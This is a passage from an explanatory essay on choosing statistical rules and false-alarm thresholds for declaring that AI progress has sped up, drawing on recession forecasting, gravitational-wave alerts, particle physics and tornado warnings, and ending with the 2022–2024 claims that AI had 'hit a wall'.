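| 1 | 7 | 1.77 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.77 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.69 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 9 | 4.08 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.69 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The probability passes 0.90 in quarter 5, and the forecaster announces a speed-up.

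The recursion is closely related to the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. If $O_n = P_n/(1-P_n)$ is the odds that the change has happened, the two steps combine into

$$O_n = \frac{O_{n-1}+\pi}{1-\pi}\,\Lambda_n$$

where $\Lambda_n$ is the likelihood ratio for quarter $n$ alone. Dividing by $\pi$ gives the Shiryaev–Roberts formula, apart from the factor $1/(1-\pi)$, which is close to 1 when changes are rare. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev proved that a fixed cut-off on the posterior probability gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm, as long as the forecaster's assumptions are correct.

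If they are, the cut-off also limits the chance that nothing has changed to 10% at the time of the announcement, so at most one announcement in ten will be false in the long run. The forecaster can check the data as often as they like without weakening this guarantee. But the guarantee holds only on average over the possible dates of the change, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is, so it fails if those beliefs are badly wrong.

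### How much depends on the starting belief

The next table applies the recursion to the same five gains with other starting beliefs. In the last column, the forecaster keeps the 5% chance of change but thinks it equally likely that the pace had already doubled before quarter 1.

| Quarter | 5% a quarter | 1% a quarter | 10% a quarter | 5% a quarter, starting at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
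| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With a cut-off of 0.90, three forecasters announce a speed-up, one each in quarters 3, 4 and 5. The forecaster who expects one change every 25 years has announced nothing by quarter 5, but would announce a speed-up in quarter 7 if later gains matched the average so far.

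With enough data, the forecasters eventually agree. Someone who thinks a change is five times less likely needs about five times as much evidence, which takes roughly $\ln 5 / 0.781 \approx 2$ more quarters at the doubled pace. Half a year is a modest delay for monthly economic data, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to act on a speed-up in AI.

### Three rules on the same data

The three rules give similar answers for the five fast quarters but not when the slow year from the CUSUM example comes first.

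| Rule | Setting | Five fast quarters only | Four slow quarters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | 5% false alarms, 10% misses | announces in quarter 4 | decides during the slow year that the pace has not doubled, and stops |
| CUSUM | average run length of at least ten years | announces in quarter 5 | announces in quarter 5 |
| Posterior probability | 5% chance of change a quarter, cut-off of 0.90 | announces in quarter 5 | announces in quarter 5 |

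Wald's test is faster in the first case because, unlike the other two rules, it doesn't allow for a change partway through monitoring. Including the slow year raises the posterior probability in quarter 5 from 0.92 to 0.94, because the forecaster no longer starts quarter 1 certain that nothing has changed.

The posterior rule is stricter than this version of CUSUM at these settings. A rough calculation suggests that if the pace never changed, the posterior rule would raise a false alarm about once in 80 years, compared with once in 50 for CUSUM. Lowering the cut-off to about 0.85 would make the two false-alarm rates match, and the forecaster would still announce in quarter 5. With a cut-off of two thirds, the forecaster would announce in quarter 4.

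### The record of the leading index

Economists first applied the recursion to the composite index of leading indicators, a monthly index of ten series, such as stock prices, that tend to turn before the wider economy does. *Scoring the Leading Indicators* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1989) evaluated the resulting probabilities with formal scoring rules. One standard rule gives each forecast a penalty of $2(P-R)^2$, where $P$ is the forecast probability and $R$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for a forecast of 0.90 is 0.02 if a recession follows and 1.62 if none does, so a forecaster can't get a good score by always sounding confident.

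Diebold and Rudebusch set the chance of a switch at 2% a month, or about 6% a quarter, and the cut-off at 95%. Filardo, in *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?*, used the same settings to test the recursion on the six US recessions between 1960 and 1990. Filardo also tested simple rules that signal a recession when the index falls for two or three months in a row. Stricter versions count only large falls.

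| Rule | Average warning before a recession | False signals |
|---|---|---|
| two monthly falls | 10 months | 9 |
| two large monthly falls | 7 months | 4 |
| three monthly falls | 7 months | 4 |
| three large monthly falls | 4 months | 2 |
| Neftçi's recursion | 8 months | 4 |

Among the simple rules, fewer false signals meant less warning. Neftçi's recursion did slightly better than this trade-off would suggest. It gave some warning of all six recessions, though the warning ranged from one month to 14. Filardo considered three of its four false signals weak and short-lived. The exception was in 1966, when growth paused and the research organisation that dates US recessions almost declared one. His description of the history is fair, but it makes the rule look better than it was, because a forecaster who had promised to announce a recession at 95% would have announced one on all four false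 signals.

These results also used the index as it stood in the late 1990s, after years of revisions. Statisticians had corrected the monthly figures and sometimes replaced components of the index to match past recessions better. When Filardo reran the recursion on the versions published at different times, the signal for the 1990–91 recession came anywhere from 14 months before it started to one month after. For the recession that began in December 1973, the range was five months before to five months after. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2004), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, describe a similar finding by Diebold and Rudebusch from 1991 that the index performed well on revised data but did not improve forecasts made with the figures available at the time.

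The method did better in the next recession. *The 2001 US recession* (Filardo, 2004) found that the recursion signalled the March 2001 downturn five months ahead in both the original and the revised data. But the number of false signals could change with the data. The rule based on two monthly falls had given three false signals since March 1992 in the data published in early 1994, seven by early 1999 and ten by 2001. Later revisions reduced the count to five.

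Such long warnings are possible because the index tends to turn before the economy does. Filardo explains that the method assumes a downturn in the index is a real shift from one distribution to another, that the recursion detects the shift quickly, and that a recession reliably follows. If the last assumption fails, the recursion can detect the shift correctly and still give a false warning about the economy. The same problem arises when a forecaster applies the recursion to AI benchmark scores but announces a change in AI's usefulness in research or at work, because the recursion only detects changes in the scores.

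### A live rule for dating recessions

In 2005, James Hamilton and Marcelle Chauvet designed a rule that uses only the growth of gross domestic product (GDP). It detects recessions that have already begun, which makes it a closer model for announcements about AI progress. Hamilton explains in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index* that one aim was to provide an objective alternative to the official recession dates, which are announced late and which outsiders might suspect of political influence.

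Neftçi's recursion assumes a one-way switch, so Filardo had to restart it by hand after each recession or false signal. Chauvet and Hamilton's rule lets the economy switch in both directions. In its current version, an expansion has a 94% chance of continuing into the next quarter and a recession has a 70% chance. Growth averages 3.9% a year in expansions and −1.5% in recessions, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points in both.

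The rule also uses later data to revise the probability of recession in earlier quarters. Suppose the economy was certainly expanding, and then GDP shrank at an annual rate of 2%. Growth that low is 5.4 times as probable in a recession as in an expansion, which raises the probability of recession from 6% to 24%. If GDP shrinks by the same amount in the next quarter, the probability that the first quarter of decline was in recession rises to 51%. Hamilton always waits for this extra quarter before reporting the index, which delays the figure but makes it more reliable.

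Hamilton announces a recession when the index passes 67% and announces its end only when the index falls below 33%. This gap stops the announcement from flipping back and forth when the index hovers around one value. In the example above, the index would stay at 51% and Hamilton would announce nothing, although two consecutive quarters of falling GDP meet a popular definition of recession.

The official dates come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession is a significant decline in economic activity spread across the economy, and the committee uses several indicators to date its start and end. The table compares the rule's delays with those in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*. The rule's two calls for 2001 are simulations based on data available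 at the time, and Hamilton published the other four in real time.

| Turning point | NBER's delay | Delay of Hamilton's rule |
|---|---|---|
| recession began, March 2001 | 8 months | 11 months |
| recession ended, November 2001 | 20 months | 9 months |
| recession began, December 2007 | 12 months | 13 months |
| recession ended, June 2009 | 15 months | 10 months |
| recession began, February 2020 | 4 months | 5 months |
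| recession ended, April 2020 | 15 months | 9 months |

The rule identified the start of every recession later than the committee did, and the end of every recession earlier. The committee's delays have ranged from four to 21 months, with the longest for the recovery that began in March 1991. Even its fastest announcement, in June 2020, came after the recession had ended, although nobody could know that yet.

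Since going live in 2005, Hamilton's rule has detected both recessions without a false alarm, but two recessions are a small sample. Some of its calls in the earlier simulations were less impressive. In November 1979, two months before the official peak in January 1980, the rule would have announced that a recession had begun that spring. In May 1981 it would have announced that the recession was over, two months before the next one began. In February 1991 it would have correctly announced a recession but dated its start to late 1989 instead of July 1990.

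Hamilton re-estimated the rule's parameters with each new GDP figure until the pandemic, when the figure for the second quarter of 2020 was so extreme that it badly distorted the estimates. He kept the parameters fixed from then on. An exceptional AI model could similarly distort a rule that keeps re-estimating the spread of ordinary gains. If one huge gain inflates the estimated spread, the rule will take longer to detect the next real change.

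A more complex rule might use more of the available information, but it would have more parameters that could go wrong in this way. In a review of dating methods, Hamilton calls this trade-off fundamental and suggests that combining the best features of several methods may help.

### The Sahm rule in 2024

The economist Claudia Sahm devised a much simpler rule that uses no probabilities. As CBS News explains in *Is the U.S. headed for a recession?*, the rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. Unemployment rose from 4.1% to 4.3% in July 2024, and the figures triggered the rule when they came out on 2 August.

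Sahm doubted the signal on the day the rule was triggered, saying that "this time really could be different" (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* noted that GDP had grown at annual rates of 1.4% and 2.8% in the first two quarters of 2024. It described the rule as a pattern observed in a small sample, with no theoretical reason to hold in future. Unemployment can also rise because more people start looking for work, which is not a sign of recession.

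No official recession had followed by August 2026, when NBER's list of recessions still ended with the one in early 2020. By then 25 months had passed since July 2024, longer than the committee has ever taken to announce a turning point, so it is safe to count the signal as a false alarm. By November 2026 the rule's reading was back below its trigger, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026).

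One false alarm doesn't make the rule useless, but it shows that a short perfect record guarantees little. A rule whose signals are wrong 28% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting nine out of nine right. Economists also design such rules already knowing when past recessions happened, which makes a perfect record easier to achieve.

Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* raises the opposite concern. People usually build these rules to produce no false positives, so there is still some risk of recession when a rule hasn't triggered. A related unemployment indicator with a cut-off of 0.3 percentage points usually crosses it after a recession has begun, so it misses the first part of the recession. Employ America argued that such rules can help policymakers respond to a recession, but not prevent one. A forecaster who publishes the probability itself,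 and not just whether it has passed the cut-off, gives people a chance to take small precautions earlier.

### Few past changes of pace to learn from

Recession forecasters can use history to estimate the chance of a switch from expansion to recession. According to NBER, expansions since 1945 have lasted 64 months on average, which implies about a 1.6% chance of a recession starting in any given month. If that chance is constant, the 12 expansions in that period put the true figure between about 0.8% and 2.7%. It may not be constant, since expansions between 1854 and 1919 averaged only 27 months, which implies a 3.8% chance a month.

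AI forecasters have much less data. Epoch AI searched four years of scores for a break and found one probable change, in April 2024. Even if that change was real, one change in 16 quarters is compatible with anything from a 0.2% to a 30% chance of a change per quarter. With the five gains from the running example, a forecaster using 30% would announce a speed-up in quarter 3, while one using 0.2% would wait until quarter 9 if later gains matched the average so far. The history of AI progress therefore leaves the timing of the announcement uncertain by a year and a half.

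To use the recursion, the forecaster also has to specify how the data behave after a change. When Chauvet and Hamilton developed their rule, they had 45 quarters of postwar recession to study, and GDP had grown in 19 of them, so they could estimate how much growth rates in recessions overlap with those in expansions. In the running example, the doubled pace is only an assumption. If the forecaster had tested for a pace 1.5 times the baseline, the probability after quarter 5 would have been 0.78 instead of 0.92, and for a tripled pace it would have been 0.58, both below the cut-off. Spreading the starting probability over several possible paces protects against a bad guess, but the forecaster still has to choose the weights without past changes to base them on.

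Revised data are a problem in AI forecasting too. METR's estimated doubling time fell when METR changed its set of tasks, and new results can shift earlier scores on Epoch AI's index. A forecaster who tests a rule on today's version of either series risks overrating it, because the same mistake made the leading index look good in hindsight. A fairer test uses the scores as they stood on each past date, which is possible only if someone has kept them.

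Recession forecasters also have an arbiter in the NBER committee. It is slow, but Filardo used its dates to count false signals, and Diebold and Rudebusch used them to score probabilities. No equivalent body decides when the pace of AI progress has changed, so two forecasters can disagree for years about whether an announcement was right, especially if one is looking at coding tests and the other at AI's effect on research. A probability such as 0.92 can be checked only if the forecaster names in advance the measure to use, the size of change that will count and the date of the check.

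## Choosing the tolerated false-alarm rate in advance

Each rule described so far has a setting, such as an average run length of ten years or a probability cut-off of 0.90, that the forecaster must choose and that determines how much risk of a false alarm they accept. But people state that risk in several units, and a number that sounds strict in one can be lax in another.

### Four error rates

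Suppose a forecaster checks an index every quarter with a rule that raises an average of one false alarm every ten years when nothing has changed. The table gives the rule's error rate in four ways.

| Error rate | Meaning | Value for this rule |
|---|---|---|
| per look | chance of a false alarm at one quarterly update | 2.5% |
| over a programme | chance of at least one false alarm in the whole monitoring period | 18% in two years, 63% in ten |
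| per year | average number of false alarms a year | 0.1 |
| among announcements | share of announcements that prove false | depends on how often the pace really changes |

People often confuse the false-alarm rate per look with the chance of at least one false alarm across all looks. Pocock's figures show that a 5% rate per look becomes a 25% chance over 20 looks. Capping the chance of ever raising a false alarm makes real changes harder to detect, especially when the baseline is unknown. Saha and Ramdas show that a rule with such a cap may then never detect a real change, so its average delay is infinite.

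Someone who hears an announcement mostly wants to know how likely it is to be false. If a rule raises $a$ false alarms a year and correctly announces $r$ real changes a year, then roughly

$$\text{share of announcements that are false} = \frac{a}{a+r}$$

For the ten-year rule, $a = 0.1$. If the rule detects a real change every two years, 17% of its announcements are false. If it detects one only every 50 years, the share is 83%.

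AI forecasters don't know which of these cases they are in. Given the earlier range of 0.2% to 30% for the chance of a change each quarter, anywhere from 8% to 93% of the ten-year rule's announcements could be false, even if it caught every real change.

Astronomers have faced the same problem. The LIGO and Virgo observatories detect gravitational waves, ripples in space from merging black holes or neutron stars, and alert other astronomers so they can point their telescopes at the source. Lynch, Coughlin and colleagues (2018), in *Observational implications of lowering the LIGO-Virgo alert threshold*, estimated what share of alerts would be real if the observatories allowed one false alarm a month.

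| Sensitivity of the detectors | Black-hole alerts that are real | Neutron-star alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| second observing run | 56% | 15% |
| third observing run | 79% | 39% |
| full design sensitivity | 93% | 73% |

The false-alarm rate is the same in every row. The alerts become more trustworthy because more sensitive detectors pick up more real mergers. The estimates are uncertain because few mergers had been observed by then. Given the published 90% range for the rate of neutron-star mergers, the 15% could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%. Lynch and colleagues concluded that astronomers should decide which alerts to follow up by the probability that an alert is real, not by the false-alarm rate.

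### A cut-off from costs

Once a forecaster has a posterior probability $p$ that the pace has changed, the costs of the two possible errors determine the cut-off. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of announcing a change that hasn't happened, and $C_{\text{late}}$ the cost of staying silent about one that has. An announcement has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and silence has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{late}}$. The forecaster should therefore announce a change when

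$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{late}}}$$

Only the ratio of the losses matters. The table shows the results of using three ratios in the running example, where the probability of a doubled pace was 0.09, 0.21, 0.47, 0.80 and 0.92 after each of the five fast quarters in turn.

| Cost of a false alarm : cost of a late call | Cut-off | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 0.20 | quarter 2 |
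| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | quarter 4 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.90 | quarter 5 |

Announcements made at a probability of exactly 0.20 would be false four times in five. That rate is acceptable if an announcement leads only to some extra testing, but not if it leads a government to halt a large industry. Users of the same forecast can therefore need different cut-offs, which is another reason to publish the probability itself.

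### The option to wait

This formula assumes a single decision, but a forecaster who stays silent today can look again next quarter. Shiryaev's version of the problem allows for this by charging for delay. In the form that Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give it, the forecaster chooses the announcement time $T$ that minimizes

$$P(T<\nu) + c\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(T-\nu)^+\bigr]$$

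Here $\nu$ is the time of the change, the penalty for a false alarm is 1, and the penalty for each quarter of delay is $c$. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) rewrites this as a penalty of $cp$ for each period of waiting and a final penalty of $1-p$ for announcing.

Suppose the forecaster considers waiting exactly one more quarter. The wait costs about $cp$, because the change may already have happened. If it hasn't, there is a chance $\pi$ that it will happen during the quarter, which would turn a false alarm into a correct announcement. That benefit is worth $\pi(1-p)$, so waiting is better whenever

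$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{\pi}{c}$$

*Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes* (2010) derives the same limit for data that arrive continuously. Announcing a change is never optimal while the odds are below $\pi/c$. The best cut-off is higher because waiting also brings new evidence.

The next table assumes a 5% chance of change each quarter and a continuous stream of results with as much information per quarter as the running example. The best cut-offs come from solving Shiryaev's problem numerically for that case.

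| Cost of a quarter's delay, relative to a false alarm | Never announce below | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.52 |

With results arriving only once a quarter, the best cut-offs would be somewhat lower, because the probability tends to jump past them. Noisier data would also lower them, because the forecaster would learn less by waiting another quarter.

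The penalty for delay may grow faster the longer the delay lasts. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of the detection problem by the engineer Vincent Poor in which each extra period of delay adds $\beta$ times as much penalty as the one before. With $\beta = 1.5$, the penalty for a delay of four quarters is about eight times that for a delay of one. The best rule is then a modified CUSUM that adds $\ln\beta$ to the statistic at every step. This kind of penalty could suit AI if a late response lets problems compound.

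Shiryaev's formula also gives every false alarm the same penalty, even if the change comes a month later. Halme and Koivunen note that a fixed cut-off on the posterior probability is still optimal under some conditions when the penalty depends on how early the announcement was.

### Many watchers

If ten forecasters each apply the ten-year rule to independent data, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm within two years is

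$$1 - e^{-10 \times 0.2} \approx 86\%$$

When one of ten forecasters announces a speed-up, the public seldom hears from the nine who saw nothing unusual. Waiting for three of the ten to agree helps, but there would still be a 27% chance of three false alarms within two years.

Real forecasters study many of the same models and benchmarks, so they are not independent. If all ten used the same rule on the same data, they would raise false alarms together and the chance would stay at 18%. The true figure for AI lies between 18% and the figure for independent forecasters, and it rises when forecasters choose different indexes, baselines and definitions of a speed-up.

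The ten forecasters could agree to share a single limit on false alarms. If each accepted only one false alarm in 100 years, the group would raise at most about one in ten years. By the delay formula for CUSUM, this stricter setting would add about 2.9 quarters to the time it takes to detect a doubling in the running example, which is a long delay for a group that might need to act within a year.

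Particle physicists call the general problem the look-elsewhere effect, because an unusual result could have turned up in many other places. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, ask whose searches should count as "elsewhere". A fluctuation that looks impressive to a graduate student with one analysis may be unremarkable to the head of an experiment with hundreds. They recommend that every corrected result state which searches the correction covers. An AI forecaster could do the same by listing every index and definition they tried.

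Someone who uses posterior probabilities can limit the share of false announcements without counting the searches. Halme and Koivunen report that the same cut-off can be used for every data stream, however many are monitored. With a cut-off of 0.90, on average no more than 10% of the announcements are false. As with a single stream, this works only if the starting probabilities are right.

### Financial-crisis warnings

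Central banks have had to state how they weigh missed crises against false alarms. The economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart popularized a method that issues a warning when an indicator, such as credit growth, passes a threshold. Researchers in this tradition pick the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of quiet periods with a false warning divided by the share of pre-crisis periods with a correct one.

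The ratio of the false-warning rate to the detection rate can favour thresholds that are far too strict. Suppose a strict threshold detects 10% of pre-crisis periods and gives false warnings in 1% of quiet ones, for a ratio of 0.10. A looser threshold detects 80% and gives false warnings in 16%, for a ratio of 0.20. The strict threshold has the better (lower) ratio, even though it misses 90% of pre-crisis periods.

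Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, replaced the ratio with a loss function:

$$L = \theta\,M + (1-\theta)\,F$$

$M$ is the share of pre-crisis periods without a warning, $F$ is the share of quiet periods with one, and $\theta$ is the weight the policymaker puts on missed crises. An indicator is useful only if its loss is lower than both the loss from always warning and the loss from never warning. With equal weights, the strict threshold above has a loss of 0.46 and the looser one 0.18, so their ranking reverses.

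Alessi and Detken believed that central bankers' $\theta$ was below 0.5, although the financial crisis might have raised it. After a crash, a central bank can still cut interest rates and lend to banks, but the public would blame it for ending a boom over a false alarm. Even a correct warning can look false if the bank acts on it and prevents the crash. The same could happen to a warning about AI that leads companies to slow down.

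The weights also contain a hidden assumption about how common crises are. If one period in ten precedes a crisis, giving the two shares equal weight makes each missed pre-crisis period count nine times as much as each false warning. Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, therefore proposed a loss function that explicitly includes the frequency of crises. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers’ loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that the results could be sensitive to small changes in the policymaker's preferences and recommended keeping the simpler version.

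Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, then questioned tuning thresholds to past data. They compared tuned thresholds with ones calculated beforehand from the costs of a missed crisis and a false alarm. If a missed crisis costs four times as much as a false alarm, the calculated threshold is 20%. When they repeatedly re-estimated an existing model of financial crises in 28 countries, the tuned threshold moved between 13% and 28%. A government could therefore receive a warning because the threshold had moved, even if its economy had not changed.

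The fixed thresholds also did better on average on data not used to fit the models, but the advantage was modest. In the simulations it was usually not statistically significant, and the fixed thresholds did better only slightly more than half the time. Fixed thresholds also depend on accurate probabilities. If a model gives a probability of 20% when the true chance is 5%, a cut-off based on costs will produce far too many warnings.

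### Gravitational-wave alerts

Several computer programs search the data from LIGO, Virgo and the Japanese detector KAGRA at the same time, so the observatories have a version of the many-watchers problem. *PyCBC Live search for compact binary mergers* (Trevor, Cabourn Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the fourth observing run, from 2023 to 2025, the observatories called an alert significant only if its false-alarm rate was below one per $N$ months, where $N$ depended on the number of active searches for mergers. With this threshold, all these searches together would raise about one significant false alarm a month.

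The false-alarm limit for each search changed with the number of searches. *Low-latency gravitational wave alert products and their performance* (2023) gives a limit of one false alarm per five months, and one per six months in a rehearsal with simulated signals. *IceCube Real-time Searches for High-energy Neutrinos Coincident with LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA Gravitational-Wave Alerts* (2026) gives one per seven months for the first part of the run. *GWTC-3* (2021) gives one per two months for mergers in the previous run. The observatories issued 79 public alerts in that previous run and later retracted some of them.

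A second, much looser tier allows up to two false alarms a day. Software sends out these low-significance alerts automatically, while people review the significant ones. The IceCube neutrino observatory checked its own data against 85 significant candidates and 945 low-significance ones. The two tiers fit the cost formula, since a quick automated check justifies a far lower cut-off than a night on a large telescope does.

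Loosening a strict threshold brings diminishing returns. Lynch and colleagues calculated that raising the tolerated rate from one false alarm per 100 years to 1,000 per year would reveal only 1.6 to 1.9 times as many real events.

### Five sigma in particle physics

Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only at five sigma. In any one place chosen beforehand, chance alone would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries. Grosso and colleagues trace the convention to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. The threshold corrected for the number of searches across the whole field. Rosenfeld estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 graphs a year in which a chance bump could pass for a new particle. That many graphs would contain hundreds of three-sigma bumps and several four-sigma ones every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35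 years.

Physicists could also fool themselves. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred graphs simulated without any new particle. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a more recent case in which two experiments at the CERN laboratory saw signs of a new particle at the same mass, with significances of 3.9 and 3.4 sigma. These signals also disappeared when the experiments collected more data.

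Physicists can now calculate the look-elsewhere correction for a single search. When the ATLAS experiment discovered the Higgs boson, the correction lowered the significance from 5.9 to 5.1 sigma. Grosso and colleagues argue for applying the five-sigma threshold after this correction, because nobody can correct for all the other searches in the field.

The high threshold also allows for mistakes in the statistical model. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) notes that if physicists underestimate their errors severalfold, a three-sigma effect may be no effect at all. It adds that after every false discovery, physicists tend to feel that the threshold should be higher.

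Some physicists object to using one threshold for every search. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) calls it "far too blunt a tool" and suggests different levels for different searches, depending on how plausible the effect is and how widely physicists have looked. They already accept 95% confidence for ruling out a particle, partly because a wrong exclusion does little lasting damage, since someone can always look again.

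That is also why five sigma would be a poor standard for announcing a speed-up in AI. Particle physicists can wait for such strong evidence because an undiscovered particle will still be there in ten years. In the running example, the test statistic after $n$ quarters at the doubled pace averages $1.25\sqrt{n}$, so this average would take 16 quarters, or four years, to reach five. A forecaster who needs a decision within a year has to accept weaker evidence.

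### Whether false alarms erode trust

One harm of a false alarm is that people may ignore the next warning. Researchers still disagree about how large this effect is, even for tornado warnings in the United States, where about three in four are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used data on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After adjusting for other differences, they found that a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

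Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, compared people's responses to tornado warnings with the false-alarm ratio in their county. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to take protective action. But the actual ratio did not predict how many false alarms people thought there had been, and people disagreed widely about what counted as one. The result therefore supports an effect on behaviour but leaves its cause unclear. Loss of trust is a less obvious explanation if people hadn't noticed the false alarms.

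*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) provides evidence on the other side from a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take it.

Simmons and Sutter have the advantage of measuring casualties, the outcome that matters most, but the areas they compared may have differed in ways they couldn't measure. Surveys come closer to individual decisions but rely on what people say they do. Together, the three studies make it plausible that false alarms reduce people's response to warnings, but they don't show by how much or that this happens everywhere.

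The findings on tornado warnings may not carry over to AI. People in tornado-prone areas receive many warnings and can judge them against a long record, whereas a single false alarm could be most of an AI forecaster's record. Companies and governments may also have reasons to dismiss a warning regardless of the forecaster's record.

A forecaster can at least check how much the dispute matters. Suppose they first judge a false alarm to be a quarter as harmful as a late call, then half as harmful once they count lost trust. The cut-off rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and the announcement in the running example moves from quarter 2 to quarter 3. If reputation matters so much that a false alarm is four times as harmful as a late call, the cut-off is 0.80.

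### Fixing the rule before the data arrive

A forecaster who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can nearly always find one that gives the answer they want, even without being dishonest. Ramdas and colleagues quote the lead author of a well-known study on "power posing", who kept checking the results and adding a few more subjects, which at the time "seemed like saving money". Someone following AI progress could just as innocently wait for one more model release to settle the question.

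Writing the rule down first removes these choices. The rule should specify the index and its version, the baseline, the size of change that counts, the cut-off, and the tolerated error rate with its unit. It should also cover what happens if the index changes or a company stops publishing scores. The rule matters most when the person applying it has something to gain from the answer, as when a company judges whether its own threshold has been met.

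The statistician George Barnard objected to such rules in 1947. Scientists decide after each batch of results whether to continue and perhaps change the experiment, but a single stopping rule assumes that they settled all this in advance. Ramdas and colleagues offer e-processes as the answer, since the guarantee of an e-process holds whenever the forecaster stops. The forecaster still has to fix the threshold for an announcement beforehand, or they could lower it to whatever level the evidence had reached.

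### Rates too low to check

It is also hard to test whether a rule has the false-alarm rate its designer promised. To be 95% confident that a rule raises no more than one false alarm every ten years on average, a forecaster would need about 30 years without one, and the models and benchmarks would change many times in that period. Ten years without a false alarm would still be compatible with a rate of about one every three years.

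Astronomers can get around this by creating data that contain no real signals. They shift one detector's recordings in time relative to another's, so that any apparent match must be due to chance. Repeating this with many different shifts can turn a few weeks of recordings into many years' worth of false alarms. Even so, Trevor and colleagues could not estimate false-alarm rates below one in 100 years for pairs of detectors, because their background data were limited.

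Grosso and colleagues describe a method in which physicists simulate about 100 experiments without a new particle and count how often chance fluctuations pass a low threshold. They then use a known formula to calculate the rate at five sigma, which would otherwise take around ten million simulations. But the formula applies only if the fluctuations follow the assumed pattern.

AI forecasters have no comparable way to produce histories in which the pace of progress stayed the same. They can simulate such histories, as Ho and colleagues did, but the false-alarm rate they get depends on assumptions about noise and release dates, and there are few real observations to test those assumptions against. They should therefore describe a promised rate of one false alarm in ten years as a result of their model, not as a measured property of the rule.

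A looser version of the rule would be easier to check. If its designer expects two false alarms a year, it should produce about six in three years. Fifteen false alarms would show that the assumptions were wrong and cast doubt on the strict version too. Six would be only mildly reassuring, because the strict version's false-alarm rate depends on rare, extreme results that the looser version hardly tests.

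## Early and late calls about AI progress, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, commentators and researchers repeatedly announced that AI progress had stalled, and some asked whether it had sped up. Few of them said beforehand what would prove them wrong. Later scores still provide a check on their calls. But this section covers a small, hand-picked set, and people remember bold claims better than cautious ones, so the share that failed is a poor guide to how often forecasters are wrong in general. The leading scores also kept rising, apart from a possible pause after GPT-4, so anyone who announced a slowdown had little chance of being right.

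### Two claims about a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI, trains large networks on large amounts of data. Marcus pointed to basic mistakes language models still made and argued that bigger networks would not fix them. He also warned that the gains from scale were only an observed pattern and might not continue.

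Marcus did not name a score or date that would count against the claim. The record on Epoch AI's index kept rising quickly for another year, until OpenAI released GPT-4. The closest thing to a wall on that index is the slowdown over the following year.

But Marcus was mainly concerned with reliability, and a model can gain points on an index while making mistakes that no competent person would. He stated no test of reliability, so his supporters and critics could both claim to be right. Marcus was more specific later that spring, when he offered a bet on five tasks he thought AI would not master by 2029. The bet can be settled clearly, but it concerns a level of ability rather than the pace of progress.

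In November 2024, claims of a slowdown came from inside the AI industry. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many commentators concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "there is no wall".

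Progress had probably sped up about seven months before these reports, and it did not slow afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in his forum post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

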